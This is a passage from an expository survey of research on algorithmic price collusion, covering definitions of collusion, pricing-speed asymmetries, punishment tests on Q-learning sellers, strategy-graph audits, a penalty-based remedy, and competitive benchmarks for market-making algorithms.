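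The sellers have no reason to abandon this arrangement. Switching algorithms would not help the learner, because the static seller never reacts to anything and no algorithm can earn more than 0.37 against its price distribution. Collina and Arunachaleswaran had first assumed that the learner would switch once it noticed its rival's profits, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). If the learner has no swap regret, an earlier theorem by Deng, Schneider and Sivan implies that the static seller cannot gain in the long run by changing its behavior either. In a game where sellers choose algorithms instead of prices, the two algorithms are therefore an equilibrium, up to an error per round that vanishes over time.

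Randomness matters here because the products are identical, so a learner would undercut any fixed price. In the example market of the earlier sections, where the products differ, a static seller can use a fixed price to lead a learner to the same prices as in the game where one seller announces its price first. The profit gain is then half as large as with identical products.

### Does one seller's strategy amount to collusion?

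Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion "may need to be expanded" to include strategies without explicit threats. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that the case is not collusion. He argues that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit, so each must have had a reasonable way to avoid colluding. The learner faces stable demand, in which each price sells with a fixed probability, and it finds the best price, as any good pricing algorithm would. If this counted as collusion, the learner's owner would have had no reasonable way to avoid it.

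In Hartline's view, only the static seller behaves non-competitively. If the learner charges just under 1, the static seller could earn almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less, but it earns 0.37. It doesn't always undercut the learner because the learner would eventually lower its price too. This makes sense in the repeated game, but Hartline defines competitive prices as those that come from an equilibrium of a single round. He thinks regulation has to curb optimizing over the whole repeated game.

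The phrase "without threats" still fits, even though the learner's reaction deters the static seller from cutting its price much as the threat of a price war would. The learner lowers its price only when a lower price has become more profitable, as any competitor would, and gives up no profit to hurt its rival. Calling this a threat would make ordinary competition a reward-punishment scheme.

The learner could also help the buyer at almost no cost to itself, which is more awkward for Hartline. If it charged slightly less than 0.37, it would make every sale and still earn about 0.37, and the buyer would pay half as much. Its high price is only one of many nearly equal best replies. Still, a seller has no duty to choose the one buyers prefer, and a program with data only on its own profits cannot identify which one that is.

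A simpler example supports Hartline. Suppose the static seller has never thought about its price and charges 1 in every round. The learner charges just under 1 and makes every sale. The buyer pays even more than in the equilibrium. Under the outcome-based definition this is collusion, even though the static seller earns nothing.

The counterexample disproves the claim that lasting high prices must come from either threats or mistakes, but that does not mean high prices that come from neither should be called "collusion". Quanta Magazine quotes Hartline as saying, "Collusion is a two-way thing." The buyer is harmed, but the word suggests a joint responsibility that the learner does not share.

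The choice of name does not make the problem easier to regulate. A manipulative seller can look just like a naive one, so Hartline concludes that regulation must address both. That would greatly extend competition policy, since it could reach a shop that merely leaves an unsuitable price unchanged. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the counterexample, told Quanta Magazine that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

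### Sellers who update at different speeds

A seller can also soften competition by repricing faster than its rival. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. The fast retailers also changed their prices more often in the 72 hours after a slow rival changed its own.

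In their model, a difference in speed can raise both prices. Each seller's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price, and there are no costs. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1. Now suppose one seller keeps its price for a week while the other can respond within that week. The slow seller knows that the fast one will follow a price cut, so it has less to gain from cutting. It also knows that the fast one will partly follow an increase.

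| When the fast seller can respond | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not before the slow seller's next change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Immediately | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

The last row is the familiar result of a game in which one seller prices first. Brown and MacKay add a reason why a seller would be stuck with its announced price: its software or routine prevents it from changing the price sooner. A pricing rule that always gives the best reply to the slow seller's price has the same effect as speed, if the fast seller cannot revise the rule during the week.

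Sellers may even want to differ in speed. If both are slow, one would give up as much as 21% of its profit to become the fast seller in the second row. If both are equally fast, prices fall back to 1, and one would give up as much as 8% of the profit it could earn at the higher prices, measured against competitive profit, to become slow again. Each seller gains individually from the difference, so they don't need an agreement.

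Brown and MacKay calibrate a larger model to the five retailers and estimate that the differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with simultaneous pricing. This is a prediction of the model, not a measured effect of installing the software. They found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason for the price differences between retailers, but they acknowledge that differences in demand could contribute. For example, slow retailers might charge more because their customers are less sensitive to price.

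"Collusion" is a poor name for this harm too, because the fast seller always charges its best reply, the slow seller responds sensibly to having a fast rival, and neither punishes the other. MacKay and Weinstein stress in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that one firm can start the process alone by adopting better software. They propose regulating how often firms change prices, or whether their algorithms may use rivals' prices. Neither rule would necessarily stop the static seller in the earlier example, because it ignores its rival's prices and never needs to update its distribution.

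MacKay and Weinstein also expect colluding firms to charge similar prices, whereas firms with unequal software may charge quite different ones. This is an unreliable way to tell the two cases apart, because the learning programs of Calvano and colleagues often settled on unequal prices.

### When both sellers choose pricing rules

The word "collusion" is easier to justify when both sellers commit to rules that respond to each other's prices. In the market where each seller's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's, the best reply to a price p is (1 + p)/2. If both sellers install this formula, they end up at the competitive price of 1. But either seller could then switch to a fixed price of 1.50. The rival's formula would set a price of 1.25, and the seller that switched would earn 1.13 instead of 1. Two best-reply formulas are therefore not an equilibrium when sellers choose rules.

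Brown and MacKay prove that simple linear rules can support a wide range of prices in this game, including the monopoly price. They exclude rules that jump suddenly from a high price to a punishment price. In their example, buyers' willingness to pay makes 1.50 the monopoly price, and both sellers can sustain it with the rule

own price = 1 + (rival's price)/3

If both sellers follow the rule, both charge 1.50 and earn 1.50. Suppose A instead charges a fixed 1.20. A would earn 1.56 if B stayed at 1.50, but B's rule lowers its price to 1.40, so A earns only 1.44. B's response makes A's price cut unprofitable, even though it is milder than ordinary competition, in which B would charge its best reply of 1.10.

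Brown and MacKay call this mechanism non-collusive because the rules depend only on current prices and have no separate punishment phase. Lamba and Zhuk, who study a similar game, call the outcome collusion. The games differ in detail, but the disagreement is mostly about whether to use the word "collusion".

Lamba and Zhuk explain the logic with two permitted prices, competitive and monopoly. A seller's program can follow one of four rules: always charge the competitive price, always charge the monopoly price, copy the rival, or do the opposite of the rival. Suppose seller A always charges the competitive price. Seller B can install the copying rule without losing profit for now, because both still charge the competitive price. When A can next revise its program, it does best to install the copying rule too and start at the monopoly price. B's program copies that price, and both sellers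 keep charging it. Permanent competition is therefore not an equilibrium, although it always is one in an ordinary repeated game.

This result depends on two assumptions: sellers can discover each other's rules quickly, and they consider only the rules currently in force. When Lamba and Zhuk let strategies also depend on the history of play, the set of equilibria is much larger and includes some with conflict between the sellers, so high prices are possible but no longer inevitable.

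In both models, each seller passes up a profitable price cut because the other's rule would respond, and each rule rewards a high price with a high price. That comes close to Harrington's definition of collusion, even though the sellers never communicate. Hartline's condition also holds, because neither seller plays its best reply. In these models, the outcome-based definition identifies a real harm, and calling that harm collusion is defensible.

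### A threat from one side

In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) study a seller that can change its price faster than its rival and can commit to a pricing rule for many periods. Its rival cares only about profit in the current period, so it cannot take part in a collusive scheme that relies on future rewards. Each seller's sales are 1 − 0.75 × (own price) + 0.5 × (rival's price), and costs are zero. The static Nash price is 1, which earns each seller 0.75, and the monopoly price is 2, which earns each of them 1.

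If the fast seller can respond instantly and never abandons its rule, its most profitable rule is to charge 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and its best reply to any other price. The rival's best alternative to 2.15 is 1.14, to which the fast seller responds with 1.05. The rival earns 0.76 either way, so it has no reason to deviate from 2.15. When the rival charges 2.15, the fast seller earns 1.21, more than its share under full collusion.

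Buyers and society as a whole can be worse off than under full collusion, because the fast seller pushes its rival's price above the monopoly level to draw customers to itself. The average profit gain is 0.94, close to the level under full collusion, but the rival earns barely more than under competition. An index based on the lowest profit, like Wang and Wu's, would be about 0.05.

The strategy-based definition also fits this case awkwardly, because only one seller runs the reward-punishment scheme and the other obeys it. Brown and MacKay's word, "coercion", describes this better than "collusion".

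The threat can work even if the rival does not understand it. In another version, the rival ignores its competitor and nudges its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit. The fast seller charges a fixed percentage of the rival's price, about 92% if it can respond instantly. When the rival cuts its price, the fast seller's price falls too, so the rival gains few customers and finds price cuts unprofitable. It ends up charging 1.73, and the fast seller charges 1.60. If both sellers had used the rival's method and set prices simultaneously, they would have reached the competitive price of 1. In Brown and MacKay's simulations with learning rivals, prices quickly reached the coercive equilibrium.

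This case complicates Hartline's proposal to judge each seller by its regret. The next table shows how much more each seller could have earned by charging its best reply to the other's recorded price, as a percentage of its actual profit:

| Case | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| Static seller and learner | Static seller: about 170% | Learner: 0% |
| Slow seller and instant responder | Slow seller: 12.5% | Fast seller: 0% |
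| Two linear rules at the monopoly price | 4% | 4% |
| Coercion with prices of 1.93 and 2.15 | Fast seller: about 19% | Coerced rival: about 69% |

In the last row, both sellers have regret, but the coerced seller has far more than the fast seller that coerces it. The calculation holds the fast seller's price at 1.93, but that price would have dropped as soon as the coerced seller cut its own. If we treat the fast seller's instant response as part of the demand that the coerced seller faces, the coerced seller has no regret, because it has chosen its most profitable price. By the reasoning in Hartline's reply, the outcome is then not collusion, since all but one of the sellers are responding as well as they can to a stable demand. An auditor who saw only the prices, without knowing which seller moved first or how quickly the other responded, could blame the wrong seller.

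## Does a test for punishment separate collusion from its imitations?

A high price can come from a threat, a learning mistake or a sensible reply to an unusual rival, and researchers cannot tell which from the price alone. In a simulation, they can stop the learning, put two programs in any situation and record what each one charges. If one seller cuts its price and the other responds in a way that makes the cut unprofitable, the market looks collusive under the strategy-based definition. If the other seller does not respond, something other than a threat is keeping the price up.

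### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran this test in their 2020 experiment, on 1,000 sessions in which the programs had settled down:

1. Both sellers charge the prices they have settled on.
2. For one period, the researchers override seller A's program and make A charge the price that earns most against B's current price. B's program carries on as usual.
3. A's program regains control, and both programs follow the strategies they have learned.
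4. The researchers compare A's total discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

When both sellers had settled at 1.78, one of the more common outcomes, B lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, in the period after A's cut, whether the cut had been large or small. A's own program also charged about 1.54 or slightly more in that period. By the demand formula, A's profit rises from 0.32 to about 0.35 in the period of the cut and falls to about 0.25 in the next, so the loss in that one period exceeds the gain from the cut. Prices then climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven periods. The cut lowered A's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and across all sessions it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

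Calvano and colleagues think the programs' response to small forced price cuts rules out a mechanical explanation. If the programs merely drifted back to their usual prices after a disturbance, prices should start rising right after the cut. Instead, both sellers first went even lower. A's program lowered its price as soon as it regained control, as if it expected the punishment, although B's price had still been high in the period before. Punishment was also harsher at the settings where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76.

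The programs never learned the grim trigger strategy, in which one price cut brings low prices forever. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the programs' random experiments during learning. Under a grim trigger, one program would sooner or later have tried a low price by chance, and both would then have kept charging low prices until another chance event led them to stop.

In their 2023 study, Calvano and colleagues applied the same test to spurious collusion. A forced price cut brought punishment from patient programs with memory that had reached high prices through random exploration. It brought none from programs that lacked memory or patience and had reached high prices because of optimistic starting values. Programs without memory cannot react to anything, so their result was certain in advance. The impatient programs with memory are a better check because they could have reacted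 but did not.

### Is each seller giving its best reply?

A second test is whether either seller could have earned more. Calvano and colleagues hold B's learned strategy fixed, calculate what A would earn from each price in each of the 225 possible situations, and compare the best price with the one A's program chooses. They then do the same for B. At the prices the sellers actually charged, both gave a best reply in 50.5% of the sessions. Averaged over all sessions, the programs earned only 0.2% less profit than they could have.

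That 0.2% looks small because it is a share of total discounted profit, which equals 20 periods of profit at a discount factor of 0.95. If both sellers charge 1.77 and one undercuts for a single period without any punishment, its total rises by only about 0.5%. In the sessions that fell short of a best reply, the average loss was about 0.4%, so the loss alone does not show that anything deterred a price cut in those sessions.

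The other half of the sessions are much stronger evidence of collusion. Their average profit gain was 0.85, far above the 0.12 that sellers can reach in a one-off equilibrium on this list of prices. At such prices, a small cut would normally raise a seller's profit at once. If the cut does not raise profit overall, the rival's later prices must be taking the gain away. Harrington's definition requires this link between one seller's price and the other's.

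However, the threat of punishment need not be credible. Calvano and colleagues also checked whether the programs gave best replies in all 225 situations, including those that arise only after a price cut, and they almost never did. A program that punishes its rival may therefore be giving up profit that a cleverer seller would keep by punishing differently or not at all. Nearly all of these sessions fail the stricter standard that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take from the theory of repeated games, which requires that carrying out the punishment be worthwhile. Calvano and colleagues reply that this is a lot to ask of programs that learn by trial and error, and that the average loss over all situations was under 2%.

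### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues object that a price cut followed by a price war and a recovery does not prove collusion. They reduce the market to two prices, the static Nash price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. With a memory of one period, a seller can be in four situations and has 16 possible strategies, so it is possible to check all 256 pairs. Only three strategies form an equilibrium when both sellers use them and experiments have become rare:

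- Always charge the low price.
- Grim trigger: charge the high price only if both sellers did so last time.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price if their prices differed.

Den Boer and colleagues count the last two as collusive, because both reward a high price and punish a cut. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found that the most successful Q-learning programs in a simplified market learned win-stay, lose-shift.

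Their counterexample is a different pair. Both sellers charge the high price in every situation except one: if A has just undercut B, both charge the low price for one period. A forced cut by A then produces these prices and profits:

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | A's profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Forced cut | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.368 | 0.337 |
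| Next period | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.337 |
| After that | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

After A cuts its price, B cuts too, prices recover, and A is worse off if its discount factor is above 0.27. Calvano and colleagues observed the same pattern. But this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. A never reacts when B undercuts, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 9% more in every period.

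A test that forces only A to cut its price fails on this example. If the researchers force B to cut as well, A does nothing and B profits, so the test detects the pair. The original sessions probably included few such pairs. The two programs in each session were identical at the start, so the forced cut would have fallen on the seller whose cuts go unpunished about half the time. Since fewer than 5% of the cuts were profitable, one-sided pairs can have made up at most about a tenth of the sessions.

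Den Boer and colleagues also criticize the use of averages. An average price path can show a clear punishment even if many individual sessions follow a different pattern. They would prefer to define a reward-punishment scheme formally and count the sessions that meet the definition. Calvano and colleagues do count the unprofitable cuts, but a cut can be unprofitable for reasons unrelated to the rival, since A's own program resumes setting its price after one period and may set it badly.

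*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can learn reward-punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions. A seller's program punishes itself after its own price cut, so an investigator who checked only whether each program reacts to its rival would miss this. The scheme deters price cuts only as long as nobody changes the program, because a seller whose rival never reacts is free to undercut permanently. It therefore fits Harrington's definition poorly, although a test that forces a price cut and then lets the program return to its learned strategy could make it look like collusion.

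### How often do two-price programs learn to collude?

Den Boer and colleagues then let Q-learning programs loose in the two-price market, with a discount factor of 0.95, and ran 1,000 simulations. The runs ended as follows:

| Strategies at the end | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both sellers use win-stay, lose-shift | 41% |
| Both use grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always charge the low price | 3.6% |
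| Any other pair | 53% |

About 57% of the runs thus ended outside any collusive equilibrium, yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Even if all the runs in the first two rows stayed at the high price throughout, they would account for only about 43 of those 75 percentage points. More than two-fifths of the joint high pricing therefore came from pairs that den Boer and colleagues do not count as collusive equilibria. A researcher who measured collusion by price would have overstated how often the programs learned a collusive equilibrium.

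The 57% depends on their definition of equilibrium, which requires a best reply in all four situations, including those that the sellers never reach at their usual prices. Suppose B uses win-stay, lose-shift, and A does too, except that A returns to the high price immediately after undercutting B. Neither seller can gain by cutting its price, because the other would respond with the low price. The pair still doesn't meet their definition, because after undercutting B, A would do better to keep its price low while B punishes it. Under Harrington's definition this pair is colluding, and some of the 53% may be like it.

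The difference in definitions also explains why the two groups disagree so sharply about similar programs. Calvano and colleagues found best replies in about half of their sessions at the prices the sellers charged, but in almost none when they counted every situation. Den Boer and colleagues found 43% in a market so small that a program has only four situations to learn. Both results support the claim that the programs often learn to play collusive strategies, but not the 2020 paper's claim that they "systematically" do so, if that means nearly always.

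### Programs that also punish price increases

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that the programs start an aggressive price war even when a rival raises its price. There seems to be no reason to punish an increase if punishment is meant to protect a high price. In some cases the programs settled on outcomes worse than the static Nash equilibrium and punished departures from those.

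Calvano and colleagues replied in their 2023 paper that this is still genuine collusion. A seller following a grim-trigger strategy also reverts to low prices after any departure, upward or downward. But they admit it is puzzling that programs that learn purely by trial and error end up punishing higher prices.

The reply is right about deterrence, because a seller that considers cutting its price faces the same loss whether or not its rival would also have responded to an increase. But Epivent and Lambin's finding weakens the idea that the programs have learned to recognize cheating. The programs may instead have learned one safe response to anything unusual, which would fit what Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 when they mapped what the programs would do after any pair of prices. In the session they show in detail, the sellers first moved towards low prices from almost any unfamiliar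 starting point and then climbed back to their usual prices, even if both had deviated at once.

The outcomes worse than Nash are a bigger problem for the test. Sellers who punish each other for leaving an unprofitable arrangement would count as colluding under it, but nobody would call them a cartel. A test for punishment therefore cannot replace the comparison with a competitive benchmark, and can only be applied to prices already known to be high.

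### Maps of strategies

Calvano and colleagues drew a strategy graph. Each point stands for a pair of prices charged in the last period, and an arrow leads from it to the pair that the two programs would charge next. Exactly one arrow leads out of each point, so following the arrows eventually leads to a pair that repeats or a cycle of pairs. With 15 possible prices for each seller, the graph has 225 points. In 92% of the sessions in the 2020 experiment, all of them led to the sellers' usual prices.

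Eschenbaum and Meylahn use such graphs to look for collusion in a smaller version of the market, where each seller can charge the static Nash price, the monopoly price or the price halfway between. The graph then has only nine points, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn could list every equilibrium that arises at some discount factor. There are 101. They sort them by the outcome that attracts the largest connected part of the graph:

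| Main outcome | Δ | Number of equilibria | Points leading straight to the outcome, average (of 9) | Points whose path runs through the busiest other point, average (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static Nash price | 0 | 28 | 6.75 | 1.00 |
| Halfway price | 0.70 | 48 | 4.33 | 5.33 |
| Monopoly price | 1 | 25 | 2.48 | 7.52 |

The audit is based on the last two columns. Competitive sellers have no reason to pass through other prices first, so most points lead directly to the usual prices. Colluding sellers have to make a price cut unprofitable, so most points lead to a low-price pair before returning to the high price. An auditor can find this bottleneck without knowing which prices the points represent.

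#### Collusion that the profit gain misses

Of the 28 equilibria with a Δ of 0, 27 contain a hidden collusive state. The simplest case is the grim trigger, in which the pair of monopoly prices leads back to itself on the graph and the other eight points all lead to the competitive price. The profit gain calculated at the main outcome is zero, even though the sellers' strategies could hold the monopoly price indefinitely.

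Whether this is a false negative depends on which price the sellers are charging. If they are charging the isolated high price, their actual profits are high, and anyone who measures Δ from those profits will notice. If they are charging the low price, buyers are paying the competitive price and will go on doing so. The profit gain then misses only a threat that has already been carried out or that never supported a high price. But an investigator who arrived after the price war would see competitive prices and could miss years of earlier collusion.

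Bottlenecks do not help here, because Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure them only in the largest connected part of the graph. They acknowledge that their audit also misses grim-trigger collusion. But the programs they trained rarely learned grim-trigger strategies, and Calvano and colleagues never observed any. In the two-price simulations of den Boer and colleagues, only 2.4% of runs ended in such strategies. Missing them may matter more when auditing rules that people write than rules that programs learn.

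#### How well the maps work on learned strategies

Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs on a list of 15 prices, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Δ had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the largest bottleneck and −0.67 with the number of points leading straight to the usual prices. Among the most patient programs with a Δ above 0.8, 223 of the 224 paths in the typical graph ran through a single point. The signal was much weaker among impatient programs, which showed little collusion.

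A correlation of 0.67 means that the bottleneck accounts for less than half of the variation in Δ, so many individual pairs would be misjudged. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the method a screen and stress that it is not a finding of collusion. A bottleneck may come from a technical constraint, or from an arbitrary choice in a situation the program rarely met in training. They propose no cutoff that would work across markets. The graph also grows quickly, reaching 50,625 points with four sellers and 15 prices. A program that keeps learning would change the graph during the audit.

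### Does it matter what keeps the price up?

These difficulties strengthen the case for judging collusion by prices alone. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) bases that case on the harm to buyers, in a passage that Bichler and colleagues quote. In the example market, raising both prices from 1.473 to 1.77 cuts the buyers' combined gain from 0.715 to 0.449. Buyers lose the same amount whether the sellers are threatening each other or have both learned badly. An outcome-based definition also lets researchers avoid a dispute about strategies that they have not settled even with full access to the programs.

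Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that firms would soon drop programs that make gross mistakes, so competition authorities should worry about high prices that are close to a best reply. But firms may keep a program whose mistakes raise profits, as in the model of Cho and Williams. Collusive strategies can also be fragile. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired each program that had learned to price high with a new partner, the average Δ fell from 0.65 to 0.14. The mechanism behind a high price determines what would bring it down more than whether it will last.

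This makes the argument about remedies the stronger one, and *Collusion by mistake* itself supports it. Abada and colleagues found that seemingly collusive profits can result from too little exploration during learning, and that more sophisticated programs might compete harder. If so, the remedy is better learning, but it may not work when punishment keeps prices high, since patient programs with memory kept prices high in the 2023 simulations despite exploring at random.

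Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a remedy aimed at punishment directly. While a program learns, they subtract a penalty from its profit:

adjusted profit = profit − λ × ½ × Σ |P(price after a rival's cut) − P(price otherwise)|

The sum runs over all the prices the program can charge, P is the probability that it charges each one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is λ for a program that normally charges 1.78 but charges 1.54 after a price cut, and zero for a program that ignores its rival. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if λ is large enough, no equilibrium that relies on punishment is a resting point of the learning process. In their simulations, the method, which also nudges programs towards competitive play, substantially reduced collusion whether sellers chose prices or quantities.

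The proof covers punishment schemes in which every threat is credible. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that Q-learning programs learn such schemes, citing the 2020 experiment, but the strategies learned in that experiment almost never met this condition. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the remedy than the theorem is.

The penalty would have no effect on high prices that have other causes. Two programs without memory that are stuck at a high price do not react to each other, so their penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for the seller who draws its prices at random. A regulator who chose this remedy after seeing only the high price would have a good chance of choosing the wrong remedy.

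Which definition to use therefore depends on what follows from calling prices collusive. A price and a defensible benchmark are enough to show that buyers are paying too much, but deciding who is responsible and what to change requires finding out how the price is sustained. Bichler and colleagues use the outcome-based definition, but they similarly write that whether high prices count as collusion in the stricter sense depends on the mechanism and on whether several firms' choices help to sustain them. Hartline likewise insists on a definition that works for lawyers as well as computer scientists.

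A remedy that fits the mechanism can still do harm if its test is too crude. Sivachandran and Paleja's penalty applies to any program that changes its price after a rival's cut, so it also penalizes a retailer that follows a competitor's lower price in ordinary competition.

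## What is the competitive benchmark when the agents are market makers?

A market maker quotes a bid, the price at which it buys an asset, and an ask, the price at which it sells. If it buys a share at 99 and sells one at 101, it earns the gap of 2, called the spread. Programs now set many of these quotes, and researchers have asked whether the programs collude by keeping the spread too wide. To answer, they need to know the competitive spread, which is usually above zero and changes with the market's risks.

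### Why a competitive spread is positive

A market maker bears two costs that a shop mostly avoids. The first is inventory risk, the risk that a share it has bought will fall in price before someone else buys it. The second is adverse selection, which arises because some traders may know more than the market maker about what the asset is worth. These traders tend to buy when the asset is worth more than the ask and sell when it is worth less than the bid, so the market maker loses money to them on average.

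*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) simulates a market in which the size of the second cost can be calculated. An asset is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. A client knows the asset's value, adds a private amount that reflects her own reasons for trading, such as spare cash, and buys one share if the total is at least the lowest ask. The private amount is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The market makers set their quotes without knowing the asset's value.

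Suppose the ask is 2, the asset's average value. The client buys 66% of the time when the asset is worth 4 but only 34% of the time when it is worth 0. The market maker loses 2 in the first case and earns 2 in the second, so it loses 0.31 per client on average. To break even, it has to charge what the asset is worth on average when the client buys:

ask = 4 × P(buys if worth 4) / [P(buys if worth 4) + P(buys if worth 0)]

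Both probabilities depend on the ask, and the equation holds when the ask is about 2.68. This is the zero-profit price, also called the Glosten-Milgrom price after a 1985 model. It exceeds the average value of 2 by 0.68. This difference is the zero-profit half-spread, and all of it covers losses to clients who know the value.

The Nash spread is the spread at which no market maker can gain by changing only its own quotes. If market makers can quote any price and the client always takes the best one, the Nash spread equals the zero-profit spread, because at any wider spread each would gain by slightly undercutting the others. The two can differ when prices move in steps, when clients do not always choose the best quote, or when market makers hold different inventories.

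### Programs that stop undercutting too early

Colliard and colleagues let two Q-learning programs quote in this market for a million clients, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The programs chose among prices from 1.1 to 14.9, in steps of 0.1. The highest static Nash price among these is 2.8. The programs' final price averaged 4.97 and was above the zero-profit price in every experiment.

By the model's formulas, a single market maker would charge about 6.55. A common price of 4.97 therefore has a price index of 0.58 and a profit gain of 0.85, both measured from the Nash price of 2.8. A market maker charging 4.97 has a half-spread of 2.97. It earns about 2.07 of that per trade, and the remaining 0.90 or so covers losses to informed clients.

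These programs have no memory of past prices, so their high prices are spurious collusion. If both charge 5.0, each earns 0.30 per client on average, although either could earn 0.59 by charging 4.9. According to Colliard and colleagues, the programs fail to undercut because profits are noisy. At 4.9, a program earns nothing if the client leaves, 0.9 if she buys an asset worth 4, and 4.9 if she buys one worth nothing. The standard deviation of this profit is 1.71, about six times the gain from undercutting. The programs try each price only about 90 times through random exploration, and an average of 90 such profits still has a standard error of 0.18. They also experiment less over time, so prices fall at first and then level off well above the benchmark.

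Colliard and colleagues found that a market maker would not want to program more exploration, because experiments cost money and a program that learned to undercut would eventually drive its rival's price down too. When the market makers chose their own learning and exploration rates, the original settings were best for each, in the sense defined in the paper.

Colliard and colleagues also ran the same market with clients whose decisions revealed nothing about the asset's value, so the zero-profit half-spread was zero. The programs quoted narrower spreads than they did with informed clients but earned more per trade, because noisier profits made undercutting harder to learn. Comparing quoted spreads would therefore make the market with informed clients look less competitive, even though its market makers earned less per trade.

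The benchmark and the learned spread can also move in opposite directions. When clients' private reasons for trading vary more, a purchase is weaker evidence about the asset's value. As the standard deviation of those reasons rises from 1 to 9, the zero-profit half-spread falls from about 2.00 to 0.36, while the programs' spreads widen. A researcher who kept using an old estimate of the benchmark would measure only part of the increase in the gap.

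### How the price step changes the benchmark

Exchanges set a minimum price step, called the tick. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, found that learning algorithms that act as market makers extract profits by tacit collusion, and that a large tick obstructs competition. A smaller tick reduced costs for traders who accepted the algorithms' quotes, but the algorithms took longer to reach an equilibrium.

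A large tick also raises the Nash price itself. In the market of Colliard and colleagues, suppose prices must be whole numbers. If both market makers charge 4, each earns 0.21 per client. A market maker that undercut to 3 would attract every buyer but earn only 0.12. Both therefore stay at 4, even though the zero-profit price is still 2.68.

The next table scores the programs' average price of 4.97 from four starting points, with the monopoly price of 6.55 always at 1:

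| Where the scale starts | Price at the start | Score of 4.97, by price |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the asset | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| Zero-profit price | 2.68 | 0.59 |
| Highest Nash price with a tick of 0.1 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Highest Nash price with a tick of 1 | 4.00 | 0.38 |

The average value is the easiest of these to estimate, but it is a poor benchmark when clients are informed. It would give market makers who only break even a score of 0.15.

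A very small tick brings the Nash price close to the zero-profit price but makes learning harder for the programs. With a tick of 0.01, Colliard and colleagues' price list would have 1,381 entries, and the same amount of random exploration would try each price only about nine times. They found that reducing the tick could widen the learned spread when the added difficulty of learning outweighed the larger gain from undercutting. A regulator who reduces the tick may therefore lower the benchmark while raising actual prices.

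In theory, two market makers are enough to bring the price down to the zero-profit benchmark, so a third would change nothing. In the simulations, however, adding more programs brought prices closer to the benchmark. If spreads narrow when a new market maker enters, they were probably above the benchmark before, but we can't tell from the change alone whether collusion or poor learning kept them there.

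### Quotes that depend on inventory

In the market of Colliard and colleagues, every trade is settled before the next client arrives, so market makers carry no inventory. Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, study the opposite case, in which clients are no better informed than the market makers but inventory is costly. Clients ask all market makers for quotes, and a better quote makes a trade more likely but not certain. Each market maker can hold up to five units, or owe up to five. Holding q units costs 0.005 × q² per unit of time, so holding one unit costs 0.005 and holding five costs 0.125.

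When the agents are market makers, the competitive benchmark is a schedule of quotes, with a bid and an ask for each inventory level. A market maker with too many units lowers its ask to sell them, while one that is short of units raises its bid. When Cont and Xiong calculated the Nash equilibrium for five and for ten market makers, those at their inventory limit accepted a loss on the next trade relative to the market price. An investigator might suspect predatory pricing after seeing only such a trade, or collusion after seeing only the same market maker's quotes on the other side.

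At the other end of the scale, Cont and Xiong define collusion as a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which no market maker can do better without another doing worse. They calculate it as if a single planner set all the quotes to maximize the market makers' combined value. In their simulation, two market makers use neural networks to choose quotes, and each learns only from its own inventory, quotes and profits. The spreads they learn are above the Nash spread. Cont and Xiong call this tacit collusion, under a definition "referring only to price outcomes".

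Two features of the simulation could account for part of the gap. Cont and Xiong first train both networks to imitate a monopolist, so the networks start at monopoly quotes and have to learn to lower them. The simulation also assumes that every request goes to one of the market makers, whereas clients can turn down all the quotes in the model used for the Nash calculation. Market makers in the simulation therefore lose less business when they both widen their spreads, and it may be reasonable for them to quote wider spreads than the calculated benchmark.

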